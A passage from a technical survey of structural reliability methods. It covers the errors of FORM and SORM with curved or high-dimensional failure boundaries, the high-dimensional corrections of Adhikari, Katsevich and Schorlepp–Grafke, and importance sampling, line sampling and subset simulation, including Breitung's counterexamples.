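| 0.1 | $0.41 \times 10^{-4}$ | $13.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |

For the smaller island, FORM's estimate is 33 times too high and SORM's is 6 times too high. Large islands don't cause such errors. In the three-input example from Barbato and colleagues, the failure region is an ellipsoid, but its far side is about 29 from the origin, where the probability is negligible.

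The reverse case is a safe region enclosed by failure, like the safe circles in an earlier table, for which FORM underestimated the failure probability by a factor of up to eight. Koduru (2008), in *Performance-based earthquake engineering with the first-order reliability method*, found closed, nonlinear limit-state surfaces in dynamic problems with cumulative measures of response. These surfaces would plausibly enclose the safe conditions, since many different patterns of strong shaking can do enough damage to cause failure. Koduru used the FORM results to bound the failure probability in these problems, and found FORM applicable to both linear and nonlinear static problems.

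### Numerical noise

A finite element program solves its equations only to within some tolerance, so the computed $g$ contains small errors that can ruin a second derivative. The usual estimate of that derivative from three runs a distance $h$ apart is

$$\frac{g(u+h) - 2g(u) + g(u-h)}{h^2}$$

If each value of $g$ is off by up to $\varepsilon$, a second derivative estimated by finite differences with step $h$ can be off by $4\varepsilon/h^2$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, the gradient has length 1 and the true boundary is a plane with $\beta = 3$. With $h = 0.001$, the computed curvature can be anywhere from −4 to 4. A curvature of 4 makes SORM divide a correct FORM estimate by 3.6, and a curvature of −4 puts a negative number under the square root in the SORM formula. With $h = 0.3$, this error in the curvature is at most about 0.00004.

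Wide spacing helps with the six-input rippled test function from an earlier section. The ripples have slopes of up to 1, as steep as the true slope for two of the inputs, so they can disturb the search as well as the curvature estimate. Zhao and Ono's fit through widely spaced points gives $\beta = 2.348$ with or without the ripples, and the second-order index changes only from 2.2732 to 2.2734. But wider spacing can also make the boundary look flatter than it is. In their two-input example, a spacing of 1.5 gives a radius of curvature of 4.03 instead of the true 3.71, though the second-order index barely changes.

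### How often the errors are large

OpenTURNS's benchmark runs FORM and SORM on 26 test problems with known failure probabilities. FORM is within 20% of the correct value on nine of them, and SORM on eleven. FORM is wrong by factors of 1.5 and 1.9 on two other problems, and by factors between 2 and 56 on six. It returns zero for seven more. On the last two, it is wrong by factors of thousands or millions, which suggests that the search failed.

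SORM is much more accurate for some of these problems. For RP53, FORM's estimate is 3.8 times too high, while SORM's is only 5% too low. For RP54, where FORM is off by a factor of 56, SORM's estimate is still 3.6 times too high. People choose benchmark problems partly for their difficulty, so we can't infer from these results how often engineers meet such errors in practice.

### Do other uncertainties outweigh the error?

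Rackwitz (2001), in *Reliability analysis*, uses extreme examples to show where and why the methods fail, but also defends them for ordinary use. Canelas, Carrasco and López (2019), in *A new method for reliability analysis and reliability-based design optimization*, summarise Rackwitz's argument that the error is acceptable because engineers are so uncertain about which input distributions and parameters to use. According to *practical first order reliability* (2012), Rackwitz considered some of the counterexamples artificial, but good for the field.

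The concrete frame supports this defence, because an error of 8% or 23% hardly matters when the choice of copula alone changed the failure probability by a factor of eight in the earlier two-load example. The steel frame is harder to dismiss, because random shaking and yielding steel are normal in earthquake engineering and the curvature correction there is about 15. The sums of exponential variables are artificial, but they show that an ordinary skewed distribution can make FORM wrong by a factor of two or three.

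An error in the approximation can compound uncertainty about the inputs. If the input distributions could make the probability wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and FORM's estimate is five times too low, the true probability could be 25 times the estimate. Breitung agrees that model uncertainty makes precise failure probabilities less meaningful, but concludes that engineers should focus on finding the configurations that lead to failure, and then report approximate distributions for the probability.

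Canelas and colleagues raise a further objection to using FORM for design optimisation. If a design change moves the failure boundary but leaves the design point and its tangent plane where they were, the FORM estimate of reliability stays the same. An optimisation program could then remove material that the structure needs, because the calculated reliability would not fall.

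## When there are many random variables

In the previous section's examples, a few strongly curved directions caused most of the error. With hundreds of inputs, the approximation can be wrong even without strong curvature, because curvatures that are negligible individually add up over many directions. Their combined effect depends on where random samples fall, and with many inputs this differs from what we would expect from two-dimensional pictures.

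### Where the samples fall

The density in standard normal space is highest at the origin, but with many inputs almost no samples fall near it. The squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of $n$ squared standard normal variables. Each of these averages 1, so the sum averages $n$ and the distance is close to $\sqrt{n}$. The distance also varies very little. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 for any large number of inputs. Chiron (2023) gives the range of distances that contains 99.99% of samples:

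| Inputs | $\sqrt{n}$ | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 15.8 | 13.1 to 18.6 |
| 500 | 22.4 | 19.6 to 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 28.9 to 34.4 |

Engineers call this shell the important ring. The density there is much lower than at the origin, but the volume at distance $r$ grows as $r^{n-1}$, which more than offsets the lower density.

With 1,000 inputs, a design point at $\beta = 4$ is therefore far inside the ring, in a region that random samples practically never reach. FORM is still exact for a flat boundary, with a failure probability of $\Phi(-4)$, because failure depends only on the coordinate along $\alpha$, the direction to the design point. Among the samples beyond the plane, that coordinate averages 4.2. The other 999 coordinates keep their usual distribution, which puts a typical failure 31.6 away from the line through the origin and the design point. Such a failure is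 31.9 from the origin, in a direction 82° away from the design point.

For the FORM estimate to be accurate, the real boundary has to stay close to the plane over a much larger area than before. This is because a typical failure is only about one unit from the design point in any one sideways direction, but more than 31 units away when all 999 directions are combined.

*Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the samples as concentrated where a very thin shell meets an "equatorial slab". The slab exists because a sample's coordinate along any fixed direction is rarely larger than 3, even when the sample is at a distance of 30 from the origin. The paper concludes that FORM may work well in many engineering problems with many inputs, but that its accuracy can't be judged from FORM alone.

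### What the distance alone guarantees

The failure probability can't exceed the probability that a sample lands at least $\beta$ from the origin, a bound that an earlier section used for two inputs. For $n$ inputs it is

$$p \le P(\chi^2_n \ge \beta^2)$$

where $\chi^2_n$ is the sum of $n$ squared standard normal variables. For $\beta = 3$, FORM gives 0.00135 for any number of inputs, while the bound rises quickly:

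| Inputs | Upper bound on $p$ for $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.98 |

With 1,000 inputs, the nearest failure point would have to be about 33.8 from the origin to bring the bound down to 0.00135.

Tightening this bound requires knowing more about the boundary, because a system that is safe only inside a sphere of radius $\beta$ reaches the bound exactly. At the other extreme, the failure region could be tiny and touch the sphere at only one point. A reliability index of 3 with ten inputs is therefore compatible with any failure probability from practically zero to 0.53.

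Enclosed safe regions appear in tests of reliability methods. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) uses a limit-state function equal to a constant minus a weighted sum of squares, so moving far enough in any direction causes failure. It reports that FORM was much less accurate on this function than the paper's surrogate model.

### Small curvatures in many directions

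Most boundaries are somewhere between the plane and the sphere. Suppose that $\beta = 3$ and the boundary is a paraboloid that bends gently towards the origin, with a curvature of −0.1 (a radius of 10) in some number of directions and none in the rest. Each curved direction multiplies Breitung's estimate by $0.7^{-1/2}$, or about 1.2:

| Curved directions | FORM | Breitung's formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
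| 1 | 0.00135 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.00135 | 0.0080 | 0.0075 |
| 30 | 0.00135 | 0.28 | 0.081 |
| 99 | 0.00135 | 63,000 | 0.95 |

With ten curved directions, the true probability is nearly six times the FORM estimate, while the SORM estimate is still reasonably close to the true value. With 38 or more, the SORM estimate exceeds 1.

The last row describes a system that is safe when every input takes its median value, has no failure point within a distance of 3 from the origin, and fails 95% of the time. A sample's coordinate $v_i$ in a curved direction brings the boundary closer by $0.05v_i^2$, which averages 0.05. Together, 99 such directions bring it closer by about 4.95, more than the original distance of 3.

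If the limit-state surface instead bends away from the origin in the same 99 directions, the exact probability is $4.6 \times 10^{-12}$. Breitung's formula gives $3.1 \times 10^{-9}$, about 670 times too high, and FORM's estimate is nearly 300 million times too high.

Adhikari (2004), in *Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions*, derives a different formula for such cases, by letting the number of inputs go to infinity instead of $\beta$. A sample fails if

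$$v_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i v_i^2 \ \ge\ \beta$$

The left-hand side is a sum of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem it is roughly normal, provided that no single curvature dominates. Its mean is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum\kappa_i$ and its variance is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum\kappa_i^2$, so

$$p \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum\kappa_i}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum\kappa_i^2}}\right)$$

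The normal approximation is almost exactly right for the system that fails 95% of the time. For the boundary that bends away, it gives $4.0 \times 10^{-11}$, about nine times too high, because it is less accurate far out in the tail.

Adhikari tests the formula against Monte Carlo simulation on exactly parabolic boundaries with 100 and 300 curved directions and $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum\kappa_i = 2$. The match is very good with 300 directions. With 100 it is acceptable, especially for small $\beta$. The number of directions needed for the formula to be accurate grows in proportion to $\beta^2$.

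In a simplified version of the larger test, with equal curvatures, even slight curvature causes large errors in FORM and Breitung's formula. Each curvature is 0.0133, which corresponds to a radius of 75 and is too slight to notice in a plot. At $\beta = 3$ the exact probability is $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$, and Adhikari's formula gives the same figure. Breitung's formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{-6}$ and FORM gives $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$.

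Adhikari's formula still approximates the failure boundary as a paraboloid. It corrects the calculated probability beyond that paraboloid, but the true boundary may not keep this shape out to a distance of $\sqrt{n}$.

### Is the design point still useful?

Several researchers have concluded from this geometry that engineers should rely less on the design point when there are many inputs. Schuëller, Pradlwarter and Koutsourelakis compared the available methods in *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) and found that procedures that perform well with few inputs may become impractical with many, while some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation can still work.

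*Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) questions the significance of the design point for strongly nonlinear problems. In Chiron's summary of the argument, nearly all the probability is in the important ring, but the design point is usually outside it. FORM and SORM fit the boundary near the design point, so their fit may be wrong where the boundary passes through the ring. The same difficulty affects importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes failure common and then reweights them. Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that for general nonlinear problems with many inputs, choosing a suitable fixed distribution in advance is practically impossible.

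In *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010) reach a similar but milder conclusion, that approximate methods may not always suit problems that are both nonlinear and high-dimensional, and that advanced simulation seems more appropriate. They add that in some extreme cases even simulation may not be applicable.

The location of the design point does not by itself support the critics' argument, because the point is also outside the ring when the boundary is a plane and FORM is exact. The argument therefore depends on nonlinearity, a condition that both the 2008 and 2010 papers include. Neither paper establishes how much nonlinearity the approximations can tolerate, or over how many directions.

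Breitung, whose formula the critics dispute, largely agrees with them. He writes that finding design points is not enough in high-dimensional spaces because the approximations get worse as the dimension increases, and that engineers will also need methods for reducing the number of dimensions.

### How many curved directions SORM can handle

The theorem that makes SORM asymptotically exact keeps the number of inputs fixed while $\beta$ grows. Katsevich and Katsevich (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Rare Events in High Dimensions*, let both grow together. With $d = n - 1$ sideways directions, they find that the relative error of the second-order formula is generally of order

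$$\frac{d^2}{\beta^2}$$

so $d^2$ has to be much smaller than $\beta^2$. The size of the error also depends on the second, third and fourth derivatives of the boundary, measured after shrinking the picture so that the design point is at distance 1.

The square comes from an approximation in Breitung's derivation, which multiplies the tail probability by $e^{-\beta s}$ when the boundary moves farther away by $s$. A more accurate factor is $e^{-\beta s - s^2/2}$. With only a few curved directions, $s$ is small and the $s^2/2$ term hardly matters. If $\beta\kappa = 1$ in every sideways direction, each $v_i^2$ averages about ½ among failures, because samples farther out sideways rarely reach the boundary. Adding up the directions gives $s \approx d/(4\beta)$, so SORM leaves out a factor of about $e^{-d^2/(32\beta^2)}$.

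Katsevich and Katsevich use this same paraboloid to show that their bound is tight, meaning that the error really is proportional to $d^2/\beta^2$ when that ratio is small. They also consider a paraboloid whose curvatures shrink as the number of directions grows, with $\beta\kappa = 1/d$. Its error doesn't grow with $d$ at all. Calculating both cases at $\beta = 4.75$, where FORM gives one in a million, shows the contrast:

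| Sideways directions | SORM error if $\beta\kappa = 1$ | SORM error if $\beta\kappa = 1/d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% too high | 2% too high |
| 30 | 4 times too high | 3% too high |
| 100 | 29,000 times too high | 3% too high |

SORM can also break down when there is no curvature at the design point. Katsevich and Katsevich give the example of a boundary that rises with the fourth power of the sideways distance:

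$$v_n = \beta + \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i^2\right)^2}{24\beta^3}$$

The leading term of the failure probability, $e^{-\beta^2/2}/(\beta\sqrt{2\pi})$, doesn't contain $d$, as if the number of inputs were irrelevant. But the next term reduces it by a fraction

$$\frac{d^2 + 2d + 24}{24\beta^2}$$

At $\beta = 4.75$ this is 27% for ten directions and 182% for 30. The second value would make the probability negative, so the expansion is no longer useful there. FORM and SORM both give $\Phi(-4.75)$ here. Numerical integration shows that this is 24% too high for ten directions and 4.7 times too high for 30.

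FORM and SORM err on the safe side here, overestimating the failure probability, because the boundary bends away from the origin. If the fourth-power term had the opposite sign, they would underestimate it.

The condition on $d$ and $\beta$ can be weaker or stricter than $d^2 \ll \beta^2$. If the boundary's derivatives shrink fast enough as directions are added, $\beta^2$ only has to be much larger than $d$. If the derivatives grow, $\beta^2$ may have to be much larger than $d^3$.

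An engineer can't use the theorem as a guarantee for a real structure. Its conditions for normal inputs include $24\sqrt{d/\beta^2} \le 1/3$, which requires $\beta$ to be at least $72\sqrt{d}$. With ten directions, $\beta$ must be more than 200, but it is commonly 3 or 4 for structures. The theorem does give how fast the error grows, and the calculations at $\beta = 4.75$ follow the same pattern.

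The formulas of Katsevich and Katsevich also spare the engineer from transforming the inputs into standard normal variables, because they use the derivatives of the original density and boundary. That transformation takes a lot of computation when there are many dependent inputs. Chiron points out that the Nataf version has to convert a correlation for every pair of inputs, which means 499,500 correlations for 1,000 inputs.

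### Thousands of inputs without large errors

The number of random inputs can't by itself determine whether SORM works. Schorlepp and Grafke argue against a view they describe as common among reliability engineers, that SORM is "hopeless to use in high-dimensional and nonlinear settings" because it is inaccurate and takes too much computation. Their examples are systems that random noise disturbs at every instant. To simulate one, they divide time into short steps and draw new normal variables for each step. Halving the step length doubles the number of inputs but hardly changes the failure probability, because the physical system is the same.

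One of their examples is a model of predators and prey in which random events affect both populations. "Failure" means the prey concentration, which starts near equilibrium, is 0.5 or more at time 10. With 4,000 time steps there are 8,000 normal inputs, so typical samples are about 89 from the origin, but the design point is only 3.5 away. SORM gives a probability of $1.85 \times 10^{-4}$, which is within the 95% interval of $1.56 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.32 \times 10^{-4}$ from 520,000 Monte Carlo runs.

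This is good evidence that 8,000 inputs do not make the method inaccurate here. It is weak evidence for the curvature correction, because $\Phi(-3.5)$ is about $2.1$ to $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ and FORM would pass the same test. A larger comparison, with 900 million simulations for each of three noise strengths, is more informative. The SORM curve closely follows the simulated probabilities over a range of prey concentrations.

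### Leaving out the small factors

The correction factor in the predator-prey model is a product of 7,999 factors, one for each sideways direction. For larger problems nobody can compute all of these factors, so Schorlepp and Grafke look for a way to approximate the product from only the largest values of $\beta\kappa_i$. This is straightforward if the strength of the noise doesn't depend on the state of the system. The sum of the absolute values $|\beta\kappa_i|$ then stays finite however short the time steps are, and the factors beyond the first few hundred are practically 1.

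In the predator-prey model, the noise gets stronger as the populations grow. The $\beta\kappa_i$ then shrink only in proportion to $1/i$, so their sum grows without limit. Leaving out the smaller ones gives a wrong answer, and the number Schorlepp and Grafke had to include grew in proportion to the number of time steps.

An example with geometric Brownian motion, a simple random process that economists use to model share prices, shows how much small curvatures can matter. The average being calculated has an exact formula, in which the curvature factor is 0.414. In continuous time, only one direction has any curvature, and it contributes a factor of 0.577. When time is divided into steps, every other direction has a tiny curvature, and together these contribute the remaining factor of 0.717, no matter how short the steps are. An engineer who kept only the large curvature would get an answer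 40% too high.

The solution comes from a theorem that Gérard Ben Arous proved in 1988. Instead of multiplying the factors $1 + \beta\kappa_i$, Schorlepp and Grafke multiply

$$(1 + \beta\kappa_i)\,e^{-\beta\kappa_i}$$

For small $\beta\kappa_i$ this differs from 1 by about $\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta\kappa_i)^2$. The squares of $1/i$ have a finite sum, so we can now safely stop after a few hundred factors. The exponentials remove the combined first-order effect of all the directions, and the method then restores it through separate terms that it can calculate without finding every curvature.

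They apply this to a pollutant spreading through a two-dimensional fluid with four vortices. The source is in one vortex and the measuring point is in the diagonally opposite one. Without random currents, almost no pollutant leaves the first vortex in the time available. On the most probable path to the measuring point, random currents push the pollutant into a neighbouring vortex, the steady flow carries it across, and random currents then push it into the last vortex.

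Describing the noise directly at the finest resolution takes about 270 million inputs. But the random currents are smooth, so 512 numbers per time step describe them almost perfectly, and 200 eigenvalues are enough for the correction factor. The whole calculation takes 1,763 solutions of the flow equations at the coarsest resolution and 1,919 at the finest, although the finest has 64 times as many grid values. Calculating the product of the curvature factors takes about an hour on one processor core.

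The SORM estimates agree well with about a million simulations at one noise strength and half a million at another. The curvature correction matters in this example. An estimate using only the exponential term does visibly worse, even after Schorlepp and Grafke scale it to fit the simulations.

The search for the design point could get stuck with almost no pollutant at the measuring point when it started from zero noise or a random guess, so Schorlepp and Grafke chose a starting current that pushes the pollutant diagonally across the fluid. Their method assumes a single design point. They acknowledge that this can be hard to establish and recommend searching from several random starts. They leave to future work a rigorous bound on the error from dropping the smaller eigenvalues.

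### Counting the directions that matter

The two 2025 papers agree once we compare total curvature instead of the number of inputs. SORM fails in the paraboloid with $\beta\kappa = 1$ because all the curvatures together move the boundary by a distance $s$, which grows with each new direction. When $\beta\kappa = 1/d$, the total curvature stays fixed as directions are added, so $s$ doesn't change. Similarly, shortening the time steps in a noise-driven system adds directions in which the boundary is almost flat, and the total effect of the curvatures approaches a limit.

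The effective dimension of a problem is the number of directions that noticeably affect the answer, and it can be far smaller than the number of inputs. The soil slope from an earlier section has 200 inputs. Its typical samples lie 14 from the origin and its design point lies at 1.23, yet its FORM estimates were within the Monte Carlo interval. A low effective dimension doesn't guarantee that FORM is accurate, however. FORM was inaccurate for the steel frame, which had three strongly curved directions out of 500.

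Engineers can try to find the important directions before estimating the probability. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) does this for simulators that don't provide gradients. An active subspace is a small set of directions, usually combinations of many inputs, along which the output varies most. Fitting a surrogate model is much easier once the problem is reduced to these directions. The risk is that many discarded directions can have a substantial combined effect even if each is negligible, as geometric Brownian motion illustrates.

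The total curvature is easier to estimate than the individual curvatures. Schorlepp and Grafke mention the Hutchinson estimator, a standard method for this. The engineer draws a random sideways vector with standard normal components and, without rescaling it to length 1, computes the second derivative of the boundary along it. On average, the result equals the sum of the curvatures.

For the boundary with 99 curvatures of −0.1, the sum is −9.9, and an estimate of it from a single random vector has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Two more runs of the model, one on each side of the design point, could therefore show that an estimated failure probability of 0.00135 is badly wrong. The estimator is less reliable when large positive and negative curvatures nearly cancel. This happened in the predator-prey model, where Schorlepp and Grafke found the estimator's variance too high and summed the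 leading eigenvalues instead.

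## Checking the estimate by sampling

Measuring the total curvature can show that a FORM estimate is wrong, but it doesn't give a better one. To get one, engineers usually use random sampling, in which they run the model itself and so use the true failure boundary instead of a plane or paraboloid. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, nearly all the runs produce safe structures, so the practical methods place more of the runs near failure.

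### Importance sampling around the design point

With draws $u_i$ from a distribution $q$ that makes failure common, the importance sampling estimate is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(u_i)\,\frac{f(u_i)}{q(u_i)}$$

Here $f$ is the standard normal density, $I$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the ratio $f/q$ is the weight. If $q$ produces a certain kind of failure 1,000 times as often as $f$ does, each failure of that kind has a weight of 1/1,000.

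Beck and Zuev point out that a single draw from $q$ would give the exact answer if $q$ were $f$ restricted to the failure region, but constructing that distribution requires knowing $p$. The usual substitute is a normal distribution with the same spread as $f$, centred on the design point $u^*$, which gives the weights $e^{\beta^2/2 - u^* \cdot u}$.

If the boundary is flat, half of these draws fail. The number of runs needed for a relative error of 10% is:

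| $\beta$ | $p$ | Monte Carlo | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 4.75 | $10^{-6}$ | 100 million | 540 |

The last column grows slowly, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) explains why it grows at all. The weights shrink by a factor of $e^{-\beta s}$ at a distance $s$ beyond the boundary, so only failures in a layer about $1/\beta$ thick contribute much to the estimate. The draws spread over a standard deviation, so fewer land in this layer as $\beta$ increases. For very rare events, the number of draws needed is proportional to $\beta$.

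### A small error bar around the wrong number

Importance sampling can correct FORM's error near the design point, but it can miss a failure region elsewhere. Suppose the search has stopped at $(5, 0)$ in Breitung's two-component system, which fails if $u_1 > 5$ or $u_2 < -4$. Of 1,000 draws centred there, about half fail. The estimate is close to FORM's $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, which is about 110 times too low, but the relative error estimated from the spread of the weights is only 7.5%.

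The formula is still unbiased, because extremely rare draws with enormous weights would make up the difference. Half of the missing probability belongs to points with $u_1 < 0$ and $u_2 < -4$, where only about one draw in $10^{11}$ lands. With such draws included, the relative standard error for 1,000 runs is about 1.5 million. The engineer's figure of 0.075 leaves them out because it is calculated only from the draws that occurred.

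Li and colleagues use a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that gives a critical number of draws for any choice of $q$. With far fewer draws, the estimate is very probably too low, provided that the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much. The critical number is $e^D$, where $D$ is the average, over failures, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one is under the ideal distribution than under $q$. For plain Monte Carlo this is $1/p$, or about 31,000 here. For draws centred on $(5, 0)$ it is about seven billion, so centring the draws there is far worse than using plain Monte Carlo.

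The remedy is to divide the draws among several centres. Beck and Zuev do this for a randomly disturbed system with two well-separated failure regions on opposite sides of the origin, using an equal mixture of two normal distributions. But dividing the draws requires a complete list of the important regions, which a search usually can't guarantee.

With many inputs, the spread of $q$ also matters. Shifting the centre changes the weights only through the coordinate along $\alpha$, so extra inputs do no harm by themselves, but changing the spread affects the weights through every coordinate. If $q$ has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1 in each direction perpendicular to $\alpha$, each of those directions multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05. The combined factor is 134 for 100 directions and $2 \times 10^{21}$ for 1,000. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few draws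 with huge weights.

A spread that is too narrow can be even worse. Li and colleagues tested a cross-entropy method, which fits a normal distribution to the failures it has found. Most repetitions gave a small estimated relative error, but a few gave a very large one. They explain this using an example with a single normal input. Beyond the failure boundary, the ideal sampling distribution falls off exponentially, but the fitted normal distribution falls off much faster. Failures far from the boundary are therefore sampled too rarely and have enormous weights when they do appear. This makes the true variance of the estimate infinite, which can't be detected from most samples.

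### Line sampling

Line sampling uses only the direction of the design point. The engineer draws random sideways coordinates, starts a line there parallel to $\alpha$, and searches along it for the distance $c_i$ at which the system fails. The rest of the line contributes a normal tail probability, so

$$p \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(-c_i)$$

SORM approximates this same average, but with a paraboloid in place of the true boundary. For the rope, every line gives $c = 4$, so one line is enough. For the offset parabola, lines displaced sideways by −1, 0 and 1 reach the left branch at distances of 2.89, 2.91 and 2.89. Ten random lines would estimate that branch's probability to within about 3%.

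The method also works well when there are many small curvatures. In the earlier system with 99 slightly curved directions, a typical random line has $c \approx -2$ instead of 3, so the system has already failed at the line's starting point. A few lines would be enough to reveal FORM's error.

The method's weakness is that the chosen direction may not point to the most important failure region, especially with many inputs, as *Asymptotic subset simulation* (Rashki, Faes and colleagues, 2025) warns. In the two-component system, every line parallel to the direction of $(5, 0)$ crosses the boundary at exactly 5 unless it starts at $u_2 < -4$. With 1,000 lines, there is a 97% chance that none starts there, in which case the estimate is $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with a sample variance of zero. The parabola's second branch is easier to find because it is on the opposite side of the origin, so a search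 in both directions along each line would cross it.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced for structures in 2001, doesn't need a design point. It approaches the failure region through a series of larger regions $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_L$, each inside the one before, where $F_L$ is the failure region itself:

$$p = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

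OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method* traces subset sampling to Kahn and Harris, who used it in neutron physics in 1951 under the name splitting. Researchers have since applied splitting to language models.

A typical calculation starts with 1,000 ordinary Monte Carlo draws. The engineer sorts them by $g$ and sets a threshold that the lowest 100 fall below. Each of these 100 points then starts a chain of ten. To extend a chain, the algorithm proposes small random changes to the coordinates and accepts each change with a probability that preserves the normal distribution. It then runs the model and keeps the new point only if $g$ is still below the threshold. Otherwise it repeats the old point. This produces 1,000 points inside the first region, and the lowest 100 of those set the next threshold. When at least a tenth of the points fail, the estimate is

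$$p \approx 0.1^{L-1} \times \frac{\text{failures in the last set}}{1{,}000}$$

A probability of $10^{-6}$ is the product of six factors of 0.1. Estimating the first factor requires 1,000 runs, and each of the other five requires 900 new runs because 100 points carry over from the previous set, for a total of 5,500.

The result is still rough, because neighbouring points in a chain are similar. With typical values in Beck and Zuev's error formula, the squared relative error is

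$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{36\,(\log_{10} p)^2}{N}$$

For $p = 10^{-6}$ and 5,500 runs, $\delta$ is just under 50%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 130,000 runs, still roughly 800 times fewer than Monte Carlo needs. Importance sampling needed only 540 runs, but that was for a flat boundary with a known design point.

Even this error is uncertain. The estimates at successive levels are correlated, because each set of points starts from the last. According to OpenTURNS, this correlation also biases the result, though the bias disappears as the sample grows. Engineers usually calculate the error as if the levels were independent, which makes the calculated error too small. With six equally uncertain levels and full correlation, the true error would be 2.4 times larger. Breitung ran subset simulation 500 times on one two-input problem and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, so a confidence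 interval based on their mean and standard deviation was misleading.

### Following the wrong slope

The thresholds depend on the values of $g$ throughout the safe region, so subset simulation lacks the invariance that Hasofer and Lind achieved. Breitung published counterexamples in a 2017 preprint, which became a journal article in 2019. In one of them, $g$ is the smaller of two functions:

$$g_1 = \begin{cases} 0.85 - 0.1u_1 & u_1 \le 3.5 \\ 4 - u_1 & u_1 > 3.5 \end{cases} \qquad g_2 = \begin{cases} 2.3 - u_2 & u_2 \le 2 \\ 0.5 - 0.1u_2 & u_2 > 2 \end{cases}$$

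The system fails if $u_1 \ge 4$ or $u_2 \ge 5$, with a probability of $\Phi(-4) + \Phi(-5)$, or $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Failures with $u_1 \ge 4$ account for 99% of this. But $g_1$ falls slowly at first and then quickly, while $g_2$ does the opposite. The exact regions for thresholds that each keep a tenth of the probability are:

| Probability of region | Threshold on $g$ | Points in region | Share from the $u_1$ condition |
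|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 0.685 | $u_1 > 1.65$ or $u_2 > 1.62$ | 49% |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.267 | $u_1 > 3.73$ or $u_2 > 2.33$ | 0.9% |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.189 | $u_1 > 3.81$ or $u_2 > 3.11$ | 7% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.111 | $u_1 > 3.89$ or $u_2 > 3.89$ | 50% |
| $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0 | $u_1 > 4$ or $u_2 > 5$ | 99% |

The error arises at the second threshold. Breitung uses 500 samples per level, so 50 points pass the threshold. On average only about 0.5 of these are on the $u_1$ side, and more often than not none are. The later chains then all start on the $u_2$ side, from which they are very unlikely to reach $u_1 > 3.7$, and the estimate approaches $\Phi(-5) = 2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, about 110 times too low.

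Breitung shows the samples moving the wrong way in this example but gives no estimate. For another example, the paper reports an estimate of $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$, against a true value of about $3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. However, the function printed for that example should lead the samples towards the correct region, so it doesn't explain why the estimate is too low.

Rashki and colleagues provide clearer numerical evidence, from a slightly modified version of Breitung's "metaball" function. Its graph has two hills with the origin between them. The nearest failures are about 4.15 to the left of the origin, behind the higher hill, so $g$ rises from 5.3 to more than 10 before it drops to zero. Monte Carlo gives a failure probability of $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, while subset simulation gives $2.58 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 58 times too low. A gradient search also missed the important region, both when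 started at the origin and when started at ten random points.

Breitung also tested a boundary with four equally important branches. Subset simulation reached all four in only nine of 50 runs, and Breitung suggests that the missing branches could bias the probability estimate downwards. That argument is weak in this example because the branches are identical. The same fraction of points passes each threshold in every branch, so losing one doesn't lower the estimate on average. Losing a branch does matter when one shrinks faster than another, as in the table.

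### Replies to the counterexamples

Au and Wang include a difficult example of their own in their 2014 book on subset simulation, and recommend looking for sudden bends in the curve of estimated probability against threshold. Breitung replies that his other examples require knowledge of the failure region's shape, which that curve generally can't provide. He acknowledges that more samples would eventually fix the estimates, but an engineer can't tell from the output that more are needed. OpenTURNS accepts that counterexamples exist and advises analysts to use what they know about the physical system.

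Rashki and colleagues describe a change to the method itself. Instead of relaxing the threshold on $g$, it moves the boundary closer to the origin, using the regions

$$F_i = \{\,g(u/\lambda_i) \le 0\,\}$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0.5 to 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, every failure point is half as far away, which is equivalent to doubling the standard deviation of every input. The regions depend only on where the system fails, so the hills no longer matter.

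They also propose stopping early. Their asymptotic subset simulation estimates the probability at a few values of $\lambda$, fits several curves and averages their predictions for $\lambda = 1$. One of the curves is

$$P(\lambda) \approx q\,e^{-a(\lambda - b)^c}$$

where $q$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. SORM has the same form, because moving the boundary changes $\beta$ in proportion to $\lambda$ and the probability falls roughly as $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. The sampler therefore supplies the constants that SORM would take from the distance and curvature at the design point.

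Their second test is a mass on a spring that softens beyond 16 mm, with a random force at each of 1,501 time steps. It fails if it moves more than 32 mm. The results for both tests are:

| Method | Metaball $p$ | Runs | Oscillator $p$ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 million | $7.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 million |
| Subset simulation | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5,500 | $8.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 8,693 |
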